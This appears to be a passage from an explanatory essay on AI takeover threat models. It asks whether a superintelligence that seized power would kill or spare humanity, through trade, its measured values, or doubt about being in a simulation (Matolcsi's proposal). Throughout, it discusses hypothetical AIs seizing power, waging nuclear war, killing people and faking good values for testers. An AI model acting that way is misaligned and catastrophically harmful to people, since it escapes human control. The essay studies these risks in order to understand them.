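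These comparisons make extreme outcomes more plausible, but they don't show that an AI would kill everyone. Unlike a crash, which has no aims, an AI could stop killing once it had defeated every army. Greenblatt points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Critics answer that coup leaders usually need people to rule over and an AI wouldn't. A middling death toll is also possible without anyone aiming for it. For example, an AI might start a large nuclear war to weaken its opponents, and Greenblatt guesses that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

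Levin's other reason is that AIs may not weigh their options as carefully as this debate assumes. When today's systems defy people, Levin writes, they are usually hallucinating or have slipped into a psychotic or malicious persona. A superintelligence with similar faults might run a physics experiment whose result overturned its worldview, and then kill everyone at great risk to itself. Such an AI could ignore good reasons to spare Earth or to harvest the Sun, so this possibility makes every prediction in the debate less certain, including those of the resource-seeking view.

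| Source | Chance of extinction, given takeover | Expected deaths, given takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 25% | About 50% |
| Levin | Up to about 78%, counting a tiny remnant as extinction | About 89% |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Overwhelmingly likely | Nearly everyone |

Levin's 78% is 29 divided by 37 and relies on the same assumption as the 89%. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) states Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, but they say on their website that it doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend.

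Their confidence depends on the claim that making an AI care even slightly about humans, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. The wide range of preferences an AI could have is evidence that few of them would lead to a good future. It is weaker evidence for extinction, because many more of those preferences would let humans survive. With so little evidence, near certainty is hard to defend, and Christiano's and Greenblatt's middling estimates seem more reasonable. But the same lack of evidence means that a slightly kind AI could still turn out to be very unlikely.

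### How much do current models care?

Researchers can at least measure whether existing AI models give any weight to weaker beings. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to compare outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and calculated how much of one good a model would trade for another. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

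Probably nobody designed that ranking. It supports both Christiano's expectation that training produces many stray preferences and Soares's warning that they may not be the ones we would choose. The researchers fitted the model's values with logarithmic curves, on which going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much value as going from 1 to 10. An agent that divided a budget between two goods valued this way would spend a fixed share on each, however rich it became. But the researchers chose the shape of the curve, and answers about hypothetical lives don't show how a model would divide up galaxies.

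Animals are a closer parallel to humans living under a superintelligence, because they are weaker and can't argue for themselves. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that most models expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than the average person on a standard questionnaire. But in dilemmas, the models chose to save one human over many animals more consistently than people did. The models were much more willing to accept harmful statements about pigs and chickens than about cats and dogs. The paper presents these results as weak evidence against the assumption that aligning AI with human interests also aligns it with those of animals.

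When choosing between members of the same species, the models favored individuals with greater mental capacities more strongly than people did. A superintelligence that extended this preference to machines might rank humans low, even if it strongly preferred humans to animals.

A model's actions may also differ from its answers. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that earlier tests of concern for animals scored only what models wrote. One such test, MANTA, put models through three rounds of arguments meant to weaken their stated concern. A model that never gave in might still book a bullfight if it had the tools to do so.

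*HarvestBench* (2026) tests models' actions more directly. Nine models made 7,201 decisions in a simulated farming task, where they could run over animals or steal from a neighbor's field. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals, while the older GPT-4o mini ran over 98.8%. Models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests they were partly protecting property.

When the researchers removed references to moral behavior from the instructions, models almost always ran over the animals. Turning off the models' step-by-step reasoning also greatly increased the number of animals run over, though by less. Much of the concern the models showed for animals therefore depended on reminders to behave morally. An AI that had taken over would get no such reminders unless it chose to remind itself.

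These results don't show that the models have no concern of their own. A model that runs over an animal to save time might go around it if the detour took almost no time, and sparing Earth would be a choice of that kind. To learn whether an agent gives up a fixed share of what it owns to be kind, or trades kindness against its other goals at a fixed rate, researchers would have to vary how much the agent owns as well as how much it loses by being kind.

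*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) examines whether training can give models a lasting concern for ecosystems. The researchers first considered teaching models that living things are useful to AI, but thought this was unlikely to make the models good stewards of the planet. They now test a preference for outcomes that benefit humans, the biosphere and the AI's continued capability together. This preference would be most useful where all three can gain. A superintelligence choosing between faster expansion and a living Earth would have to give something up, so it would also need to value the biosphere when no outcome benefits all three.

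The researchers also identify a problem with measuring that value. Outsiders can study the most advanced commercial models only through their behavior, and test scores can distinguish trained models from untrained ones without showing how deep the new preference goes. Two models might protect the same forest in every test, one because it values the forest and the other because it has learned what testers reward. They would behave differently only when the reward no longer mattered to them, such as after a successful takeover.

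## Could trade, or doubt about whether it is in a simulation, lead it to spare Earth?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if it got something in return. Humans could offer it goods or work. If they had nothing it wanted, someone else, such as aliens or the descendants of a more successful humanity, might offer it something to spare them. Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that an AI has some motive to keep humans alive, and counts trades of this kind among the possible motives.

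### Comparative advantage

Trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at making everything. Hall gives an example in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of *Beyond AI*. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbor Joe can make only one of either. You spend an eight-hour day making 64 widgets, Joe spends his making 8 doohickeys, and you give him 12 widgets for all 8. You now have 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe has 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours.

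You give up two widgets for each doohickey you make, while Joe gives up only one. Economists call this Joe's comparative advantage in doohickeys. If he sells you doohickeys for between one and two widgets each, you are both better off.

Hall concludes that AIs will gain by trading with us however productive they become, and sees this as one reason to expect them to behave well. He also argues that lying and stealing benefit an AI only in the short run, and that an AI with an unlimited lifespan would have a very long time in which it could be caught. He cites World Bank figures from 2006 in which natural resources make up only 2% of the wealth of rich countries, while people's skills and institutions make up about 80%. Anyone who seized such a country's land and destroyed its society would therefore lose most of its wealth.

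But those figures describe economies in which people do the work. A superintelligence could supply the skills itself, and would then mainly need more matter and energy. Hall himself points out that an agent furthers its goals more by using a resource than by leaving it to an agent with different goals. He also warns that large differences in ability among AIs could remove the pressure to cooperate.

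### When taking is worth more than trading

In Hall's example, trade saves you half an hour a day, enough time to make four widgets. Even if you paid Joe barely more than the eight widgets he could make by himself, you would gain less than eight. So if you could replace his house with a machine that made ten widgets a day, you would gain more by taking his land than by trading with him.

Joe's position gets worse as you become more productive. Suppose you become a thousand times faster at making both goods. You still give up two widgets to make a doohickey, so you still gain less than eight widgets a day by trading with Joe, even though you can now make 64,000 a day. The machine you could put on his land has probably improved as well.

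The theorem of comparative advantage compares trading only with leaving each other alone. It doesn't rule out that one side might do better still by killing the other and taking its property, as a contributor to the online discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* notes. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the same point using the economist David Ricardo's classic example of trade between England and Portugal. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, it would still be efficient for each country to specialize, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what the dictator wanted. People who refused the dictator might die, whereas a country that refuses to trade in Ricardo's model just has to make everything for itself.

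Yudkowsky adds that Europeans could get richer by taking Native Americans' land than by leaving them on it and trading with them, because their labor wasn't necessarily worth more than the land. Another contributor to *Comparative advantage and AI* calls it "wildly mistaken" to think that the colonists traded little with Native Americans. If that contributor is right, the example is even less encouraging, because substantial trade didn't stop the colonists from taking the land.

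Joe could also die without any violence. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to live on. You would never pay Joe more than 16 widgets for his day's work, because you could make the doohickeys yourself for that. If your demand for land and energy raised the price of a day's food to 20 widgets, Joe would starve, even though he would still be better off trading than not trading.

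Trade alone would save Earth's sunlight only if humans could use it to produce more of what the superintelligence valued than the superintelligence could produce with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

### Could an indifferent AI rule humans instead of replacing them?

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful. Thompson models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and it buys if humans can punish theft harshly enough and would lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it.

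Thompson then weakens humanity's position step by step. If humans can't punish the superintelligence but can flee to a rival, it steals less to avoid driving them away. If they have nowhere to go, a patient superintelligence taxes them as a ruler would, because taking everything would leave less to take later. If it has no long-term stake in their output, humans can refuse to produce more than they need to live unless it pays in advance. On this account, the worst outcome requires a shortsighted superintelligence that humans can neither punish nor escape.

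But the superintelligence must also want what humans produce more than what it could produce in their place. Suppose the people in some region produce 100 units a year and it takes 40 of those units. If its own machines could produce 1,000 units there, it would gain by replacing the people, and the more weight it gave to future output, the stronger its reason to replace them would be. The people's threats to stop working would have no effect either.

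The model therefore fits an early AI that still depends on human industry better than a superintelligence with a Dyson swarm. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, similarly argues that whether an AI attacks depends on how much it expects to gain from conflict compared with cooperation. An AI that isn't sure of winning has less reason to fight. Trade might prevent conflict while the AI still needs human industry, but it would protect humans less as the AI became stronger.

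### Trade without contact

Some people hope that a superintelligence would engage in acausal trade, which is trade between parties that can't communicate or affect each other but can predict each other's choices. Suppose Ann and Ben live in separate universes. Ann loves forests, Ben loves statues, and each cares about what exists in both universes. Ben is about to clear a forest to make room for one statue, while Ann could easily put up ten.

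If Ann builds the ten statues only when she predicts that Ben will spare the forest, and Ben can work this out, he has a reason to spare it. He gives up one statue and gets ten. Nothing passes between them, but both get more of what they want. The deal works only because Ann's choice depends on Ben's. If she were going to build the statues anyway, Ben would clear the forest and have eleven.

Soares argues that an agent good at this kind of reasoning would cooperate only when that got it more of what it wanted, and humans about to release an AI usually can't give it such a reason to cooperate. They can't read its mind well enough to know whether it will keep a promise after it takes over. They would release an AI that planned to break its promise as readily as one that planned to keep it, so the AI would gain nothing by keeping it. Soares adds that anyone who could read an AI's mind that well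 could probably build one that didn't need bribing.

He also rejects some attempts to improve the offer. Humans can't buy half the universe from an AI by promising it a small part of that half, because the AI would do better to keep everything. They are also unlikely to gain much by threatening to mistreat simulated copies of it, because an agent that gave in to such threats would attract more threats.

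### Matolcsi's offer of ten planets

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, accepts much of this but argues that Soares overlooked the strongest version of the idea. In Matolcsi's version, a humanity that succeeded in building a superintelligence with good goals, and then settled much of the universe, rewards the unaligned AI for sparing Earth. Earlier versions of the idea go back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

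That civilization would simulate many societies about to build advanced AI. When an AI took over one of these simulated worlds, the civilization would watch what it did. To pass the test, the AI would have to leave its humans unharmed, prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, and change its own code so that it would let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It would have to make this change before it became intelligent enough to tell whether its world was real.

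An AI that passed would get ten planets in the real universe, while one that failed would get at best a computer to run on. Matolcsi doesn't want to punish an AI for failing, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the offer isn't a threat.

Now suppose that an AI takes over the real Earth and can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. It wants as many real planets as possible. Let *p* be the chance that it is in a simulation that rewards sparing humans. Sparing them gains it ten planets with probability *p*, and loses it one planet, Earth, with probability 1 − p. It should spare them if

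10p > 1 − p,

which means that *p* must be greater than 1/11, or about 9%. The AI could then settle other stars and eventually become certain that its world was real, since nobody would bother to simulate so much. By then it would already have made itself unable to harm the humans on Earth.

**Adding the delay.** Sparing humans could also slow the AI's expansion, and then it would lose far more than one planet. If it loses *C* by sparing them in the real world and gains *R* in a simulation, the threshold becomes

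p > C / (C + R).

A month's delay puts about a quarter of a galaxy out of reach. Assuming 50 billion stars per galaxy and one planet per star, that is about 12 billion planets. The AI would accept the deal for a reward of ten planets only if it thought the chance that its world was real was below about one in a billion.

Matolcsi therefore proposes finding out how much an AI expects to lose through delay and giving it considerably more than that. He thinks humanity could easily set aside up to a ten-millionth of its future resources for this, or about 2,000 galaxies. Even if aliens might claim territory during the delay, he estimates that waiting a year would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of what it could reach, because any such aliens are probably at least 100 million light-years away.

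| What the AI loses by sparing humans | Threshold if the reward is ten planets | Threshold if the reward is 2,000 galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, with no delay | 9% | Almost zero |
| A month's expansion | Over 99.9999999% | 0.015% |
| A year's expansion | Over 99.9999999% | 0.18% |
| A year's expansion, with aliens approaching | Over 99.9999999% | 9% |

Delay makes the original offer far too small, but a civilization that owned billions of galaxies could offer enough. Even the larger offer might not keep the AI peaceful during the takeover. Matolcsi acknowledges that if killing many people improved the AI's chance of winning the whole universe, that benefit could outweigh any reduction in its reward.

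### How likely would the AI think it was in a simulation?

The answer depends on how the AI reasons about its own existence. Suppose humanity had a 1% chance of success and would run 1,000 simulations if it succeeded. Every AI that seems to have taken over Earth would be simulated if humanity succeeded, but if humanity failed there would be only one such AI, and it would be real.

Under self-indication, the AI reasons as if it were drawn at random from all possible AIs in its position. It gives success a weight of 1,000 × 1% = 10 and failure a weight of 1 × 99% = 0.99, so it puts the chance that it is simulated at 10/10.99, or 91%, and accepts ten planets. Under self-sampling among such AIs, it puts the chance at 1% no matter how many simulations humanity would run, and would want more than 99 planets.

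An AI might instead choose whichever policy got the best results across all possible histories. Sparing humans would gain it an average of 1% × 1,000 × 10 = 100 planets and lose it an average of 0.99, so it would spare them. For this AI, one simulation with a reward of 10,000 planets would be as good as 1,000 simulations with ten planets each. Soares concludes that the number of simulations doesn't matter. Matolcsi agrees for AIs of this kind, but would still run many simulations in case the first AI to take over reasoned by counting copies of itself.

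An AI that valued only the real universe could still accept, because it would receive its reward there. But it would gain nothing if it was certain that its own world was real and gave no weight to other histories. Soares expects a superintelligence to be able to tell when its world is real. Matolcsi replies that a young AI can't know what computers exist outside its world, and that simulators could interfere with its senses and even its thoughts. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the simulators could use physical planets under an artificial sky.

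The AI might also refuse to take the simulation argument seriously. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with so little patience for abstract arguments would struggle to take over the world, but he concedes that some politically shrewd people would never act on an argument about simulations. Another commenter thinks that an AI open to such arguments would fall for all sorts of invented offers and never take over. This objection is weaker when the expected payment is large and the chance of receiving it isn't tiny, but the AI would still have to tell good offers from bad ones.

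### Is success too rare?

Soares's main objection is that humanity may have succeeded in too few histories to offer enough in trade for all the histories where it failed. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Someone who is 20% confident that humanity will succeed needn't think that it succeeds in 20% of branches. The problem may be so hard that humanity fails in nearly all of them, or so easy that it succeeds in nearly all, and we don't know which.

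Suppose success required 75 fair coin tosses to land the right way. Only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would succeed. If each successful branch had 10²² stars, the survivors could trade all of them and get only about a quarter of a star in each failed branch.

Matolcsi replies that the AI's trading partners could come from branches that split off 200 years ago rather than today, or from any civilization similar enough to ours to have thought of the same plan. They could also simulate societies less competent than their own, so an AI that took over an incompetent society would have reason to suspect that more competent versions existed and were running the test.

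Greenblatt supports him by arguing that if Soares's existence lowers the risk of takeover by even one part in 10 billion, and a small quantum event could have prevented his birth, then success must be far more likely than 75 coin tosses would imply. Greenblatt admits that the argument is rough. Soares answers that he meant 75 tosses as the point at which survivors could no longer trade for a star, not as an estimate. He agrees that fewer than 75 changes made 50 years ago would very likely have been enough.

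The proposal could still fail even if the most extreme figure is ruled out. If one branch in 10 billion succeeded, the survivors would have to spend about 15% of everything they owned to make up for a month's delay in all the others, and they couldn't make up for a year's. If 10% succeeded, a ten-millionth of their resources would cover a year's delay more than 50 times over. The argument therefore depends on the share of branches that succeed, which nobody knows to within many powers of ten.

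Soares also argues that the people more likely to care about us are less likely to survive to trade for our rescue. People in branches that split off very recently might think of us as themselves, but if we fail, nearly all of them probably fail too. People in more distant branches are more likely to survive, but they have many more failed civilizations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

The payers would also have to know what each AI wanted. One might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. The payers could observe this in a simulation. Matolcsi argues that the variety wouldn't make the rescue more expensive, provided that the payers chose which AIs to pay in proportion to how often each kind arises. If 1% of failed branches produce obelisk-builders, 1% of the payments should go to them.

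### Would other simulators want something else?

An AI that suspects it is in a simulation still has to guess what the simulators reward. Soares sees no particular reason to expect them to reward kindness to humans. They might just as easily reward an AI for making corkscrews or for pursuing its own goals well.

Matolcsi thinks an AI that wonders who might be simulating it would most naturally suspect humanity's descendants. It would find itself on Earth just as humans are inventing advanced AI, and people whose ancestors lived through that moment would be among the most likely to be interested in it. He published the plan partly so that AIs could read it and learn that some humans really want to carry it out.

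However, a hostile AI could also run simulations and reward young AIs for ignoring humans. One commenter argues that if AIs win far more often than humans, they could easily run more simulations than we could. Matolcsi replies that the rewards take most of the resources. Some humans would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would never give up more than one. This is a good answer when only Earth is at stake, but it is weaker when sparing humans also delays the AI's expansion by a year, because AIs would then have much more reason to offer competing rewards.

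Some simulators might care about neither humans nor AIs. In 2025, Matolcsi asked how an AI could tell whether its simulators cared about humans, octopuses or rocks. He was commenting on *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, an essay that proposes rewarding AIs for kindness to all weaker beings, even in simulated worlds where logic seems different. He suggested that the AI start with deals among branches of history that split when ChatGPT came out, because the winners there would be easier to identify, and then gradually include stranger partners. He still mostly stood by his original proposal.

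### Would the winners pay?

The people offering the trade would get nothing for themselves, since their own Earth would already be safe. They would give up at least ten planets in their universe to save one in another. Soares guesses that people could have more fun in one big universe than in two half its size, so the trade might not be worth making even if it worked. Oliver Habryka suggests that someone who wanted more living Earths could build or simulate them at home.

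Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for anyone who wants only to maximize total happiness. But many people also want their friends and children not to die, and don't think a new Earth elsewhere would make up for their deaths. The proposal needs only a small minority of such people, provided that they can spend their share as they like in the future.

They might change their minds by then. One commenter compares Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all their future earnings on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answers that an adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of those earnings. The commenter replies that even this could seem like a lot to people who had a use for every galaxy.

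Others warned him that binding promises could be dangerous if acausal trade also made blackmail possible, so he weakened his own. He now promises that if he lives to see humanity succeed, and nobody has found a serious new objection, he will argue for the plan and spend a significant fraction of his resources on it if necessary. If an AI thought there was a 50% chance that anyone would keep such a promise, doubling the reward would make up for the doubt.

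### Payment by aliens

More simply, the AI might meet aliens who want to buy humans from it. It could scan people's brains before killing them, store the scans and offer them for sale when it reached the aliens' territory. Soares thinks this is more likely to affect what happens to us than payments from other branches are.

Soares moved closer to Matolcsi's position after the two tried to agree on terms for a bet. He had argued that distant aliens running simulations couldn't work out which AIs really arise, and would waste most of their payments on AIs that never existed. Matolcsi persuaded him that the aliens could watch for a species in their own territory that was about to launch a dangerous AI, and use that case as their sample. Soares withdrew the objection, but said that the simulation then added nothing, because the aliens could reveal themselves and buy the AI's makers from it instead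 of hiding and later rewarding it for sparing them.

Greenblatt describes why aliens might feel obliged to spend resources rescuing other civilizations. If three civilizations each have an independent 50% chance of losing control of their AI, and all agree in advance that any survivor will spend resources to rescue the others, each raises its chance of surviving from 50% to 87.5%. They wouldn't need to meet first if each could later work out which of the others would have kept the agreement. Greenblatt supposes that evolved life controls 1% of all resources and would spend a millionth of them on such rescues. That comes to a hundred-millionth of all resources, over 50 times what AIs would lose by waiting a year.

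Soares compares this to asking healthy people to share an insurance policy with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumor, since competent civilizations could see that we were a bad risk and insure only each other. Greenblatt replies that they should decide as if they didn't yet know how competent they were, just as people buy insurance before they get sick. Soares thinks they would distrust an offer that required them not to think too hard about it. He also expects failures to be correlated, since most members of the pool will fail if controlling AI is very hard. Still, he came to accept that the share of aliens who would feel obliged to pay isn't vanishingly small.

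The aliens would probably buy copies of human minds. Brain scans would take up little space and could be stored indefinitely, while keeping people alive on Earth could delay the AI's early expansion. In Hanson and colleagues' model, an expanding civilization from Earth meets another after about 200 million to 2 billion years. Suppose the AI sees a 10% chance of meeting buyers who would pay extra for a living Earth. If a month's delay loses it a quarter of a galaxy, those buyers would have to pay, on average, at least two and a half galaxies extra to make up for the loss. Each civilization in the model eventually holds at least 100,000 galaxies, so some could afford this, but they would have to value living humans that much more than scans.

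Matolcsi would give the AI ten planets for leaving people alone but only two for killing them and running their uploaded minds. If delay mattered to the AI, he would give it much more than ten for not killing people. Aliens might not share his preference for keeping people alive, or might want human minds for purposes no human would accept. The AI could also sell the same scans of human minds repeatedly, so a buyer who gave people a good life couldn't be sure that a cruel one hadn't bought them too.
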